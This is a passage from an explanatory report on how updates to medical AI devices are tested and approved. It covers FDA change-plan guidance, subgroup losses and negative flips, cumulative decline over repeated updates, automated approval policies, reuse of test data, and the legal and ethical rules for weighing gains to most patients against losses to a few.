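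Porter, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *Machine unlearning as a governance imperative for clinical AI*, discuss this last case. Machine unlearning means changing a model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain data, for example because a patient withdrew consent. They warn that a skin model that unlearns one group's melanoma cases may do worse for other patients with similar skin. They want health services to specify in advance which subgroups to recheck after each kind of change and which non-inferiority margins apply. This is also good advice for ordinary retraining, where the manufacturer could also choose convenient groups afterward.

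Group labels also need consistent definitions. FDA gives the example of a manufacturer and a health system that both record "sex", with one meaning sex at birth and the other self-reported sex. A hospital that applied the manufacturer's subgroup results to its own patients could then use the wrong figure for some of them.

### Groups nobody listed

The patients an update harms most may have something in common that the manufacturer never thought to test for, such as having been scanned on an old machine. A paired test identifies the patients the old version got right and the new version gets wrong, so the manufacturer can look for what they share.

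In the 1,000-patient example, 80 of the old version's 850 correct answers were for patients in the small group. If negative flips were spread evenly, about 3 of the 30 would fall in that group, but 15 did. If everyone in the group was scanned on the same old machine, analysts searching the equipment records would probably find the pattern even if nobody had planned to test that machine.

Such a search also finds patterns that aren't real. Among 40 irrelevant characteristics, about two will look significant at the 5% level by chance. The manufacturer should check any pattern on new patients, because reusing the same test data makes results less trustworthy. It should not dismiss a pattern merely because the group wasn't in the plan.

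Neither method works if the records don't contain the shared characteristic or the test includes none of the affected patients. FDA's draft warns that poor representation in the test data can hide performance problems. It also warns about misleading patterns that occur in both the training and test data. If every melanoma photograph in both sets includes a ruler, a model that has learned to recognize rulers will pass. Testing at hospitals that supplied no training data makes this error easier to find.

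A limit on the total number of negative flips gives some protection to unidentified groups. The example has 30 negative flips among 1,000 patients, so no unidentified group of 100 people in the test can have lost more than 30 percentage points of accuracy. If the update had caused only 10 negative flips, the maximum loss would be 10 points. No limit on the overall change in accuracy gives this protection, because one group's gains can cancel out another group's losses.

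### What FDA asks about testing

In an appendix to its December 2024 guidance, FDA lists questions for manufacturers to consider when they write a plan. The most relevant ones, in paraphrase, are:

- How will the manufacturer show that the update performs as well as or better than earlier versions, including the original?
- Which high-risk subgroups does it need to test?
- How will it check that a gain in one measure, such as sensitivity, doesn't cause an unacceptable loss in another, such as specificity?
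- How will it decide on the number of patients?
- Which unusually difficult cases will it test?
- What clinical considerations determined the acceptance criteria?

The question about sensitivity and specificity would reveal the rise in missed illnesses in the 1,000-patient example. The subgroup question could reveal the small group's loss, if the manufacturer thought to check that group.

FDA also asks how the manufacturer will account for errors in the reference standard. Such errors can make an update look safer than it is. Suppose 10% of the diagnoses in the small group are wrong, at random. On average, the 15 losses and 5 gains would then appear as 14 losses and 6 gains, so the measured loss would shrink from 10 points to 8. Worse labels would shrink it further, making a non-inferiority test easier to pass. The manufacturer therefore has much less reason to find accurate labels for a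 non-inferiority test than for a superiority test, where random errors make it harder for a good update to pass.

FDA also asks whether errors in the reference standard tend to coincide with the model's errors. If the radiologists who labeled the new training data also label the test data, the new version is scored as correct when it repeats their mistakes. The old version learned from other radiologists, so it doesn't get this advantage. Some of the new version's apparent gains would then be false.

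FDA comes closest to asking about individual flips when it asks whether the manufacturer will run stored data from earlier patients through the updated model, and whether it plans to tell people about clinically meaningful differences between the old and new results. A manufacturer that compared the old and new results for every stored case would know whose results had changed, but it would need the true diagnoses to know which changes were for the worse.

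### What FDA leaves unspecified

FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), the transcript of a public webinar, describes these questions as helpful considerations that don't cover every risk. FDA staff also said in the webinar that a plan should help show that the changed device remains as safe and effective as the unmodified one. But FDA does not define "as safe" for cases where an update corrects the answers for two patients and makes a third patient's answer wrong.

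The December 2024 guidance sets no standard margin, level of power or minimum number of patients per group. It recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the last modified version, but does not specify that all three versions must be tested on the same patients. It does not recommend counting negative flips or set a limit on them.

FDA also allows different kinds of acceptance criteria. The cancer imaging example uses fixed minimum levels of sensitivity and specificity. A fixed minimum can permit a large loss of performance if the original device is well above it. Fibresolve's fixed target for sensitivity was 11 points below its first version's result.

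A manufacturer could therefore give a reasonable answer to every question on FDA's list and still release the 1,000-patient update. It could compare overall accuracy with both earlier versions, check sensitivity and specificity, and test subgroups by age and sex. If the small group consisted of patients imaged on one old scanner, its 10-point loss might not appear in the results.

Like IMDRF, FDA could ask for flips to be reported without limiting them. It would need only the number of answers in each group that stayed right, became wrong, became right or stayed wrong, which is eight numbers for the 1,000-patient update.

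## Stopping small losses from adding up over many updates

An update can pass a fair test and still make the software slightly worse, because a non-inferiority margin permits a small loss. If the manufacturer then tests the next update only against this version, the margin permits another small loss. Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where a new drug may only have to be nearly as good as the last one.

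### How eight passed tests can cost eight points

Suppose a device is right for 85% of patients, and each update lowers its true accuracy by 1 percentage point. The manufacturer tests each update only against the previous version, with a margin of 2 points. If each update changes 10% of results and is tested on about 7,850 patients, it has an 80% chance of passing. A manufacturer that tries ten such updates can expect to release eight, which lowers accuracy to 77%, or 80 fewer correct answers per 1,000 patients than the original device gave. Each of the eight passed correctly, because it was within 2 points of the version it replaced.

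Bigger tests make this worse because they are more likely to pass an update that causes a small loss. With only 1,962 patients, the same update would pass about 29% of the time, because a test that small can't easily show that a 1-point loss is less than 2 points. But retraining is cheap, so a manufacturer could keep trying until an update passed.

Small groups are most at risk because they need wide margins. With a 5-point margin, an update can lower a group's accuracy by 2 points and still pass comfortably if the test is large enough. Eight such updates would lower it by 16 points, even if accuracy for everyone else rose each time.

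A manufacturer may release a slightly worse version for innocent reasons. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) mentions simplifying a model, using fewer inputs to save money, and repeatedly overfitting the training data. It also gives examples of worse motives from drug companies, which have made pointless changes to extend patents or to keep changing the product that competitors had to match.

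So far, the evidence for bio-creep in medical AI comes from simulations. The Russian mammography product mostly improved over its five versions, and few manufacturers seem to retrain often enough for small losses to add up. The risk will grow if change plans make frequent updates normal.

### Adding the original version as a comparator

FDA recommends testing each update against both the original device and the last modified version. In the example, the first update is 1 point below the original and passes 80% of the time. The second is 2 points below the original, exactly at the margin, and passes about 2.5% of the time. A third update would almost never pass.

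This works well for a device that only gets worse. It works less well for one that improves first. The table gives the lowest accuracy that could pass with a 2-point margin, ignoring chance:

| Update must be within 2 points of | Device starts at 85% and never improves | Device starts at 80% and improves to 88% |
|---|---|---|
| Latest version | No limit | No limit |
| Original version | 83% | 78%, in a single update |
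| Original and latest versions | 83% | 78%, over several updates |
| Every approved version | 83% | 86% |

If each update is compared only with FDA's two comparators, patients can gradually lose everything they gained from earlier updates. Comparing it with every approved version prevents this. One question in FDA's December 2024 appendix refers to "previously validated versions, including the original version", which a careful manufacturer could take to mean all of them.

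The original version used for comparison can also change. On the 510(k) route, a manufacturer making a new submission must compare its device with the version FDA cleared before any changes under the plan. But FDA says that once it clears a later submission that includes those changes, the changed device can serve as a predicate. If a device lost 2 points between each clearance and the next, it could lose 8 points over four rounds. An FDA reviewer might notice the trend because the manufacturer has to describe current performance, but the required comparison would not show it.

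FDA wants a plan's impact assessment to describe the cumulative impact of all the planned changes. If a plan lists three changes that may each lower sensitivity by 2 points, the assessment should alert the reviewer to a possible total loss of 6 points. The reviewer could then ask for a limit on the total.

However, this assessment is a forecast, because the manufacturer writes it before the updates exist. It may also leave out the effect of repetition, since annual retraining could appear in the plan as one change even if the manufacturer does it eight times. FDA's separate recommendation to test the planned changes together is more useful here because testing produces a measurement.

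### Policies for approving a series of updates

Feng, Emerson and Simon studied rules that could approve or reject a long series of updates automatically. They call an update acceptable if, compared with an earlier version, it is non-inferior on every measure and better on at least one.

A manufacturer can get around this rule by trading one measure for another. Suppose the margin is 5 points, and sensitivity and specificity both start at 80%. The first update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25. The second raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but after both, sensitivity and specificity are 78.75%. The second update would fail a comparison with the original version, because it improves neither measure.

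The study included four simple policies:

- Fixed: never update.
- Blind: approve every update.
- Reset: approve an update if it is acceptable compared with the latest approved version.
- Baseline: approve an update if it is acceptable compared with the original.

Reset and Baseline test each update at the 5% error level, but neither limits how many errors accumulate over a long series of updates. Two more elaborate policies do. In both, an approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any version approved before it.

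The simpler of these is aACP-BAC, short for "automatic algorithmic change protocol" and "bad approval count". It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer proposes a new version and states how long it will wait for a decision.
2. As results from new patients arrive, a program compares the proposal with every approved version, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first failure.
3. If another version wins approval in the meantime, the proposal has to pass against that one too.
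4. The program approves the proposal if it passes every comparison before the deadline.
5. Each proposal uses up part of an error budget. In the simulations, the budget allowed an average of at most 0.2 bad approvals in any window of 15 periods.

If that budget is spread evenly, each proposal gets an error chance of a little over 1%, compared with 5% under Reset. A proposal's share becomes available again once the proposal leaves the window. Without a window, the budget would eventually run out and even excellent updates would fail.

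The other policy, aACP-BABR ("bad approval and benchmark ratios"), rewards real progress with a larger budget. An approved version becomes a benchmark if it proves superior to the previous benchmark. The policy limits

expected bad approvals / expected value of (1 + new benchmarks)

to 0.2, so a manufacturer expected to set four new benchmarks in a window could have one bad approval instead of 0.2. The policy counts benchmarks rather than approvals because a manufacturer could collect approvals by switching back and forth between two similar models. It also limits the share of false benchmarks.

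### What the simulations found

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times, with a 5-point margin for both sensitivity and specificity. In the first scenario, the manufacturer proposed slightly worse versions over 200 periods, alternating between the two measures. In the second, proposals improved for 15 periods and then switched between declining and improving every ten periods, for 100 periods in total. In the third, the manufacturer retrained the same model on a growing set of patients for 40 periods.

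The table shows the average number of bad approvals in the worst window, and sensitivity:

| Policy | Declining: bad approvals | Declining: final sensitivity | Rising and falling: bad approvals | Rising and falling: final sensitivity | Growing data: average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 78.8% | 0 | 69.7% | 57.4% |
| Blind | – | – | 15 | 71.1% | 92.2% |
| Reset | 1.18 | 71.5% | 0.02 | 80.1% | 84.0% |
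| Baseline | 0.06 | 77.9% | 6.3 | 74.9% | 84.5% |
| aACP-BAC | 0 | 77.8% | 0 | 79.9% | 82.5% |
| aACP-BABR | 0 | 77.7% | 0 | 79.9% | 82.5% |

The study left Blind out of the first scenario because it always ended with a useless model. Reset approved about nine updates there, which together lowered sensitivity and specificity by about 7 points each. Baseline prevented most of that loss but failed in the second scenario, because once the software had improved, a version much worse than the current one could still beat the original. The two policies with error control did well in both scenarios.

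The study also measured the benefit of good updates, using average performance over time. In the third scenario, average sensitivity under aACP-BAC was 1.5 points lower than under Reset, which supports the paper's conclusion that error control reduces performance only slightly. But it was almost 10 points lower than under Blind, because aACP-BAC took longer to approve real improvements. That gap is probably larger than it would be for a marketed device, since the simulated model began with only 20 training patients. Every policy that allowed updates ended at about the same sensitivity.

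The results favored caution less in a fourth scenario, where large improvements were available in every period. Average sensitivity was 79.0% under Blind, 77.1% under Reset, 75.7% under aACP-BABR and 75.3% under aACP-BAC.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their policies can't control errors forever without blocking too many good updates. They suggest that human experts could review the device thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between. For a manufacturer that retrains once a year, comparing each update with every approved version is probably the most useful part, and it needs no elaborate budget. The policies could also treat sensitivity in each subgroup as a separate measure, but the simulations tested only the whole population.

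### When the patients change over time

The error limits assume that patients are independent and identically distributed, as if each new patient were drawn at random from an unchanging population. In real hospitals, the patient population changes over time. Suppose the old version is right for 85% of patients all year, and an update is right for 90% in winter but 80% in summer. A winter test correctly finds that the update is better, and testing more winter patients would not change that result. The hospital installs the update in spring, and patients get worse results all summer.

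The 2019 study simulated this problem too. When patients changed but the ranking of the versions did not, aACP-BAC still kept bad approvals rare. When the ranking changed, aACP-BAC had an average sensitivity of 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. Bad approvals are also hard to define then, because an update that looks harmful this month may be the best version next month.

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, tried a policy that adjusts how cautious it is. Her method, learning-to-approve, runs several approval strategies side by side, from very cautious to approving almost everything. After each period, it updates the weight of each strategy according to how well that strategy's choices performed on the latest patients:

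new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−*λ* × loss),

where loss measures errors and *λ* sets how fast the weights change. Suppose two strategies start with equal weights and have losses of 0.1 and 0.3. With *λ* = 1.6, about the value in her simulations, their weights become 58% and 42%. After five such periods, the better strategy has 83%.

The software can also abstain, which means giving no prediction and incurring a fixed loss. If no version is reliable, the method learns to abstain more often. It can therefore guarantee that the average loss stays below the loss from always abstaining plus a margin. The population no longer has to stay the same, but the guarantee holds only if the change from one period to the next is limited. It also requires correct diagnoses for a sample of patients in every period, which a hospital may not have for months or years.

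In four simulated settings, the 12-strategy version of the method did as well as or better than the best single strategy. Its results on real data were less impressive. Feng used records of more than 40,000 intensive care patients in Boston from 2009 to 2019 to predict deaths in the hospital, retraining the model every quarter. The original model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. Learning-to-approve kept the average loss at about 0.08, but approving every update did slightly better, at 0.075. Privacy measures blur the dates in these records, which may have hidden some of the changes the method is meant to handle.

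A guarantee that a model is better on average over several years also doesn't ensure that it is better in every subpopulation or at every time, as Feng and colleagues warn in their review of clinical AI quality improvement. Learning-to-approve mixes several versions and abstains at random, so whether a patient gets a prediction can depend on chance. That would be hard to explain to a doctor, and it makes negative flips harder to trace to a particular update.

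### Reusing test patients

Frequent updates need frequent tests, and new test patients with reliable diagnoses are expensive. Reusing the same patients saves money, but a manufacturer that sees the results can tailor the model to those patients. For example, it might notice that the model misses three people from one clinic and adjust the model until it catches them, which raises the test score without helping anyone else.

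Repeated testing can let an unacceptable version pass by chance, even if every test uses new patients. If a manufacturer tests 20 unacceptable versions and each has a 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Reusing patients can make that chance much higher if each result influences the next version. FDA asks manufacturers that reuse test data, in its list of questions, how they will prevent this kind of bias, but it does not prescribe a method.

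Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, a paper with several FDA co-authors, propose keeping the test set hidden and telling the developer only whether each update passed. The developer can still learn something from that. There is one possible first update, but two possible second updates, depending on whether the first passed, and four possible third updates. For *T* updates, the number of possible tests is

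2*ᵀ* − 1,

or 1,023 for ten updates.

The simplest protection, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error equally among all possible tests. If the total is 5%, each of the 1,023 tests gets about 0.005%. Keeping 80% power would then take about 3.6 times as many patients as a single test at the 5% level. Without the extra patients, many good updates would fail.

The paper instead proposes that when an update passes its test, its error allowance goes to the next update. A developer confident that every update is good could put the whole 5% on the first test and pass it along after each success, so that every update faces an ordinary 5% test. If one fails, no allowance is left, so a less confident developer would hold some back. The paper also accounts for the fact that successive versions are usually similar, which makes the correction less severe. In its experiments, these methods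 limited bad approvals and approved substantially more good updates than earlier methods.

A developer who is told only "pass" or "fail" can't look for patterns among negative flips, because that requires knowing which patients were affected. A manufacturer could solve this by investigating flips in one set of patients and using a separate, sequestered set to decide on release. This requires more patients, but a manufacturer that studies every flip in its only test set soon has no independent test left.

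### Learning, potential and retention

A fixed set of test patients also becomes less representative over time. But if a manufacturer replaces the patients at every update, it can't tell whether a better score comes from a better model or easier patients. Burgon and colleagues propose three measures to separate these effects.

Let *S*(*i*, *j*) be the score of version *i* on test set *j*, for example its AUROC. For update number *V*:

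learning = *S*(*V*, *V*) − *S*(*V* − 1, *V*)

potential = *S*(*V* − 1, *V* − 1) − *S*(*V* − 1, *V*)

retention = weighted average of *S*(*V*, 0), *S*(*V*, 1), …, *S*(*V*, *V* − 1)

Learning is how much better the new version scores than the old one on the new patients. Potential is how much the old version's score drops when it moves from the old patients to the new ones, which is how much there is to regain. Retention is the new version's average score on earlier test sets. The reported change in performance equals learning minus potential.

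In the pneumothorax experiment by Wu and colleagues, fine-tuning the Boston model on NIH cases raised its AUROC from 0.782 to 0.850 on NIH patients and lowered it from 0.878 to 0.610 on Boston patients. This gives:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 0.850 − 0.782 | +0.068 |
| Potential | 0.878 − 0.782 | 0.096 |
| Change in performance | 0.850 − 0.878 | −0.028 |
| Retention | Score on Boston patients | 0.610 |

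A manufacturer that reported only each version's score on its own test set would show a slight decline, from 0.878 to 0.850. The learning measure shows that the update helped NIH patients considerably, but the retention measure shows that it was close to useless for Boston patients.

Whether low retention matters depends on who still uses the software. Burgon and colleagues consider it a possible concern when earlier test sets represent part of the current intended population. If Boston has to install the update, its patients will be worse off. If Boston keeps the old version, or if the old test set came from a scanner no hospital uses anymore, low retention may do no harm.

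Burgon and colleagues tested the measures in three chest X-ray simulations, each with an original model and four updates. They defined patient populations by image collection and type of X-ray equipment, and repeated each simulation 25 times.

The first two used the gradual population change in which performance held up when the researchers retrained the whole model, but not when they retrained only its last layer. Learning closely followed potential with full retraining. When they retrained only the last layer, learning never reached potential but retention stayed stable, so performance fell because the model had failed to adapt to the new patients, not because it had forgotten the old ones.

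The third simulation moved more quickly through three populations. Potential and learning rose sharply whenever a new population appeared. Performance peaked at the second update, when potential was lowest, which suggests that the test patients had become easier. At the third update, performance fell slightly on a harder test set while retention rose. A manufacturer judging by performance alone might have preferred the second update simply because its test set was easier.

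None of the three simulations produced a large loss of retention, probably because the populations overlapped from one step to the next. The simulations are therefore stronger evidence that the measures can explain a change in performance than that the measures can detect a harmful update.

Retention also has a weakness as a protection against bio-creep. Burgon and colleagues give older test sets less weight, multiplying the weight by e^−0.5, or about 0.61, for each step back in time. By the eighth update, the original test set has only about 1% of the total weight. If a group of patients appears only in that set, the model's accuracy for that group could collapse and barely change the retention score. A manufacturer could avoid this by reporting the new version's score on each earlier test set separately, next to the score of the version released at the time.

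Burgon and colleagues offer free software for calculating the three measures. They state that their paper does not represent FDA policy, and FDA does not require manufacturers to use these measures or any of the approval policies above.

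## Deciding on an update that helps most patients and harms some

A good test can show that an update lowers accuracy for one group, but not whether the benefit to everyone else justifies that loss. In the 1,000-patient example, the new version gives 40 more correct answers in the large group and 10 fewer in the small one. US device law would probably allow this update. Ethical rules for such decisions conflict, mainly over whose losses count for more.

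### What US device law requires

On the PMA and De Novo routes, FDA requires "reasonable assurance" that a device is safe and effective. Under the regulation that defines this standard (FDA, 2012), a device is safe if its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks and the evidence shows no unreasonable risk of illness or injury. It is effective if it gives clinically significant results "in a significant portion of the target population".

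The regulation sets no numerical threshold for a "significant portion", but the large group, with 90% of the patients in the example, would surely qualify. The update could therefore count as effective even if it were useless for the small group.

A reviewer who wanted to protect the small group would find it difficult to argue that the update is unsafe for them. FDA's *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) describes an unreasonable risk as one that no set of reasonable patients would accept for the probable benefit. Patients in the small group might well accept software that is right 70% of the time if they had no other software.

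The reviewer can draw better arguments from the same guidance. FDA considers how benefits vary across a population and whether patients have other approved options. The old version is one such option, and it is better for the small group that the update harms. If FDA can identify the patients who benefit, it may authorize the device only for them.

In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, an implant substantially helps about 75% of patients with a severe disease, but the surgery kills 1%, and nobody can predict who will benefit. FDA would probably approve the implant for everyone, partly because these patients have run out of other treatments and most are willing to take the risk. An AI update is different if a hospital can identify the small group of patients it harms, because the current version already works better for them. By its own reasoning, FDA should then limit the update to the larger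 group it helps.

However, that guidance isn't binding, and most AI devices take the 510(k) route, where the standard is substantial equivalence. RAPS reports that a new device can meet this standard without having the same balance of benefits and risks as its predicate. It must be "as safe and effective" as the predicate, and a manufacturer could argue that a version with higher overall accuracy is.

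The wording on change plans is also ambiguous. FDA's December 2024 guidance calls for updates to keep the device safe and effective "across the intended use populations", which could mean in each population or in all of them combined. Only the first meaning would protect the small group.

None of these standards requires an update to preserve each patient's earlier correct answer. If the 30 negative flips were spread evenly across all 1,000 patients, a reviewer would have little legal basis for objecting to them.

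### What anti-discrimination law adds

In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by health care providers that receive federal money. The rule applies the ban to software that supports decisions about patients' care. It also requires providers to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

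This duty has large gaps for updates. It falls on the hospital, although the manufacturer can see how an update changed the results for each group and the hospital usually can't. An X-ray model may also do worse for one ethnic group even if its only input is the image. And patients scanned on an old machine are not a protected group.

Enforcement is another weakness. The harm in the example is unintentional, so a legal challenge would probably have to rely on "disparate impact", which means that a neutral practice has worse effects on a protected group. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules.

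EU equality directives ban the equivalent, called indirect discrimination, by race or ethnic origin in health care and by sex in services generally. A practice that puts such a group at a particular disadvantage is lawful only if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. In the example, better answers for 900 patients are a legitimate aim, but harming the other 100 is hardly necessary if the hospital can keep the old version for them.

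These directives do not cover age discrimination in health care, although some national laws do. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism* warns that a model can become biased against older patients after authorization, for example by learning from existing disparities in treatment. It adds that correcting a biased model can take a long time under EU device law, so strict review of updates can also prolong discrimination.

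Applying discrimination law still requires an ethical judgment. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* explains that treating similar cases differently is discrimination unless there is a significant enough moral difference between them, and that deciding what counts as significant enough is a value judgment.

### Four decision rules

A regulator, manufacturer or hospital could use any of these rules:

- Total benefit: choose the version that gives the most correct answers.
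- No group worse off: reject an update that lowers any group's accuracy.
- Priority: give extra weight to gains and losses in the group that is already worse served.
- Minimum standard: reject a version that falls below a set accuracy in any group.

The table applies them to three cases, with a priority weight of 5 and a minimum standard of 75%. The first case is the familiar example. In the second, the small group starts out better served, and the update lowers its accuracy from 99% to 89% while raising the large group's from 83% to 88%. In the third, hospitals already use the new version from the first case and are considering going back to the old one.

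| | Total benefit | No group worse off | Priority | Minimum standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group worse served | Update | Keep old version | Keep old version | Keep old version |
| Small group better served | Update | Keep old version | Update | Update |
| Possible return to old version | Keep new version | Keep new version | Return | Return |

The argument for total benefit is that a correct answer is worth the same whoever gets it. With 40 net gains in the large group and 10 net losses in the small one, this rule favors the update unless a loss counts more than four times as much as a gain.

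Critics can object that the same people may be harmed every time. A supporter might reply that most people are in the majority for some diseases and the minority for others, so nearly everyone gains in the long run. That is a good reply if the patients harmed just happened to be scanned on an unusual machine, but not if they belong to an ethnic minority with little data in most training sets, because their losses may not even out.

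The rule that no group may be worse off protects the small group completely, but it withholds a benefit from the majority. In the large group, 55 patients would have gained a correct answer from the update and 15 would have lost one. Those 55 patients count too, even though nobody will ever tell them what they missed.

The rule's choice between two versions depends on which came first. The third case has the same versions and patients as the first, but in the third case the rule favors the version it blocked in the first, because that version is now the existing one. A supporter could reply that blocking an update takes nothing away from the majority, who keep the version they had, but the order in which a company happened to develop two models is a poor reason to prefer either. The rule also becomes stricter as the groups get smaller. If every patient counts as a group, it bans all negative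 flips, and therefore most retraining of neural networks.

The priority rule rests on the idea that a benefit matters more to people who have less, and it does not depend on which version came first. Its main difficulty is choosing the weight, since the rule would approve the update with a weight of 3 and reject it with a weight of 5. Some common calculations contain a weight that nobody chose deliberately. For example, averaging the two groups' accuracies gives 82.8% for the old version and 80% for the new one, but this counts each patient in the small group nine times as much as each patient in the large group.

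Another method is to make high error rates count disproportionately:

penalty = 900 × (large group's error rate)*ᵏ* + 100 × (small group's error rate)*ᵏ*

With *k* = 1, the penalty is the number of errors, and the update lowers it from 150 to 120. With *k* = 2, the update lowers the penalty from 22.8 to 18.0. With *k* = 3, it raises the penalty slightly, from 3.5 to 3.6. So someone with a fairly strong concern for worse-served patients can still favor this update.

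Any such number needs a defense against the charge of being arbitrary, and so does the weight of 1 that total benefit uses. A more serious objection is that the group with the lowest accuracy isn't always the worst off. Patients at a wealthy private hospital with a rare scanner may get excellent care in every other respect.

A minimum standard is easier to explain to patients than a weight, but it allows any loss that leaves a group above the minimum. With a minimum of 75%, a group's accuracy could fall from 95% to 76%. Both versions in the example would fail a minimum of 85%, because even the old one is right for only 80% of the small group. Withdrawing the old version might leave those patients with something worse. A minimum is therefore most useful when it is based on what patients would get without the software.

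There are options besides releasing an update to everyone or rejecting it. *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* proposes four possible actions: proceed, collect more data or validate further, restrict use or add safeguards, and pause or retire the software. If hospitals can run separate versions for the two groups, all four rules can lead to the same solution. The rules conflict only when everyone has to use one version.

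### When some errors are worse than others

The rules described so far treat all wrong answers as equally bad. But FDA's benefit-risk factors distinguish false positives, which can lead to unnecessary treatment, from false negatives, which can deprive a patient of effective treatment.

In the earlier example with 200 ill patients, the update avoids 40 false alarms but misses 10 more illnesses. If a missed illness is more than four times as bad as a false alarm, even the total-benefit rule rejects the update. If all 10 missed illnesses are in the small group, rejecting the update protects that group, even though the rule gives it no priority. If the large group had instead gained 40 detected cancers and the small group had 10 more false alarms, the greater severity of a missed cancer would strengthen the case for the update.

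Patients' views are a good source for this ratio. The FDA considers studies of patient preferences, and notes that people may especially want to avoid a false negative for a severe disease. A preference study should include enough patients from the small group, because the missed illnesses would be theirs.

### Choosing the baseline

The small group's 10-point loss is a comparison with the old version. With hypothetical figures for two other baselines, the same update can look better or worse:

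| Baseline | Accuracy in the small group | Difference with the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone, in a difficult specialty | 65% | +5 points |
| Doctors alone, in an easier specialty | 75% | −5 points |
| Old version | 80% | −10 points |
| Best competing product | 85% | −15 points |

A manufacturer has an incentive to choose the first comparison. FDA's guidance permits several of these comparisons because the alternatives it covers include care without a device.

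For a 510(k) device with a change plan, the old version is the natural baseline. Under section 515C, FDA may clear the plan only if the device remains safe and effective without the planned change. A manufacturer therefore can't easily defend a harmful update by claiming that the old version was unacceptable, unless that version has become worse since FDA cleared it.

The old version may well have become less accurate over time, which is another reason to run both versions on today's patients. If its accuracy in the small group has dropped from 80% to 68%, a new version that is right 70% of the time is a slight improvement. Doctors' results without the software are more useful as a minimum standard. If a version does worse in some group than doctors working without it, it shouldn't guide decisions about those patients.

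Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that a comparison between doctors and software can give different results for the whole population, a local community, a protected group or patients with one disease, and that there may be no obvious reason to prefer any of these levels. This is a bigger problem for a regulator making one decision for everyone than for a doctor with one patient, who should usually rely on the narrowest relevant group with enough data.

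The software's accuracy can also differ from that of the doctors who use it. *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (Gerke, Babic and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of older software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. Physicians performed no better with it than without it, and in some ways worse.

They also discuss a hypothetical update to a patient monitor that gives warnings 15 minutes earlier, with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate. This apparent improvement could lead staff to doubt the alarms and ignore them if patients still seem well when the alarms sound. The ideal comparison is therefore between doctors using the old version and doctors using the new one.

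### Harm from changing a device and harm from leaving it alone

Many people believe that harming someone is worse than failing to help them. On this view, a company that releases the update causes 30 wrong answers, while one that keeps the old version only fails to prevent 60. Even a moderate form of this belief could change the decision. If a lost correct answer counts more than twice as much as a gained one, the 30 losses outweigh the 60 gains, whichever groups the patients belong to.

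But the distinction is less clear for software than for surgery. Most of the future patients who will get a wrong answer because of the update have never had an answer from either version. The company is choosing which of two imperfect versions they will get, not taking back a diagnosis, and keeping the old version is also a choice. The distinction matters more for someone with an implanted device or a chronic disease, who may have relied on the old version for years.

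A better reason for caution is that change itself can cause errors. Hatherley cites research in which people working with AI performed much worse just after an update, because their expectations still fitted the old version, though their performance eventually recovered. Sparrow, Hatherley and colleagues add in *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?* (2024) that this risk exists even if the software only gets better, since doctors may trust it too much or too little. These risks justify rejecting updates with trivial benefits, but they are temporary, so they don't justify a permanent preference for the old version.

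Manufacturers already have reasons not to update a device. Gerke and colleagues note that proposing an update takes money and effort. It also signals a deficiency in the current product, which is awkward if FDA then rejects or delays the update. Treating harm from change as much worse than harm from inaction would strengthen those incentives.

### The "update problem" debate

In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2019) asked whether a regulator that has authorized a medical AI should allow only that version or let the software adapt. This became known as the update problem. They argued that the choice between locked and adaptive software doesn't address the main risks, which come from changing patients, changing links between symptoms and disease, and unstable models. They proposed continuous monitoring.

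Monitoring could reveal the small group's loss if someone checked the results by group, but only after the update had affected patients. The regulator would still have to decide whether the loss was acceptable.

Gerke and colleagues went further and argued that regulators should evaluate the whole system around the software, including staff, training and insurers' payment rules. At its fullest, this approach might have FDA authorize software for one hospital at a time. They think today's regulators can't do that, and recommend smaller steps such as testing how staff respond to the software. Still, authorizing updates hospital by hospital would help in the example if a few hospitals treated most of the small group, since those hospitals could keep the old version.

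The disadvantage is that patients at different hospitals would then get different software. Hatherley and Sparrow (2023), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, distinguish this variation between sites from change over time. If each hospital's copy learns separately, some copies may stop improving and become effectively obsolete. But a single model for every site may work best only for the largest group, or be mediocre for everyone. Hatherley and Sparrow describe the choice as a trade-off between the health of dominant groups and that of marginalized groups.

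Hatherley and Sparrow worry less about change over time, which they think should not in itself raise equity issues if regulation ensures that outcomes improve. This seems too optimistic, because in the 1,000-patient example the small group loses accuracy even if every hospital gets the same new version.

Sparrow and colleagues raise a different objection, which concerns software that keeps learning from patients during use. They argue that this learning is medical research because its main purpose is to help later patients. They conclude that it needs ethical review and that there is a strong case for requiring consent. If the software learns from many hospitals together, some people who contribute data will get worse treatment after it updates. In their view, that violates the ban on using people merely as a means to benefit others. The objection could also apply to an ordinary update if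 it was trained on records from the group it harms.

Supporters of "learning healthcare systems", in which hospitals routinely learn from the care they provide, reply that oversight should depend on an activity's risks and benefits, not on whether it counts as research. Sparrow and colleagues answer that a different label wouldn't make the worse treatment easier to justify. That is true, but classifying an update as research wouldn't settle the matter either, because an ethics board would still need a rule for weighing 40 gains against 10 losses.

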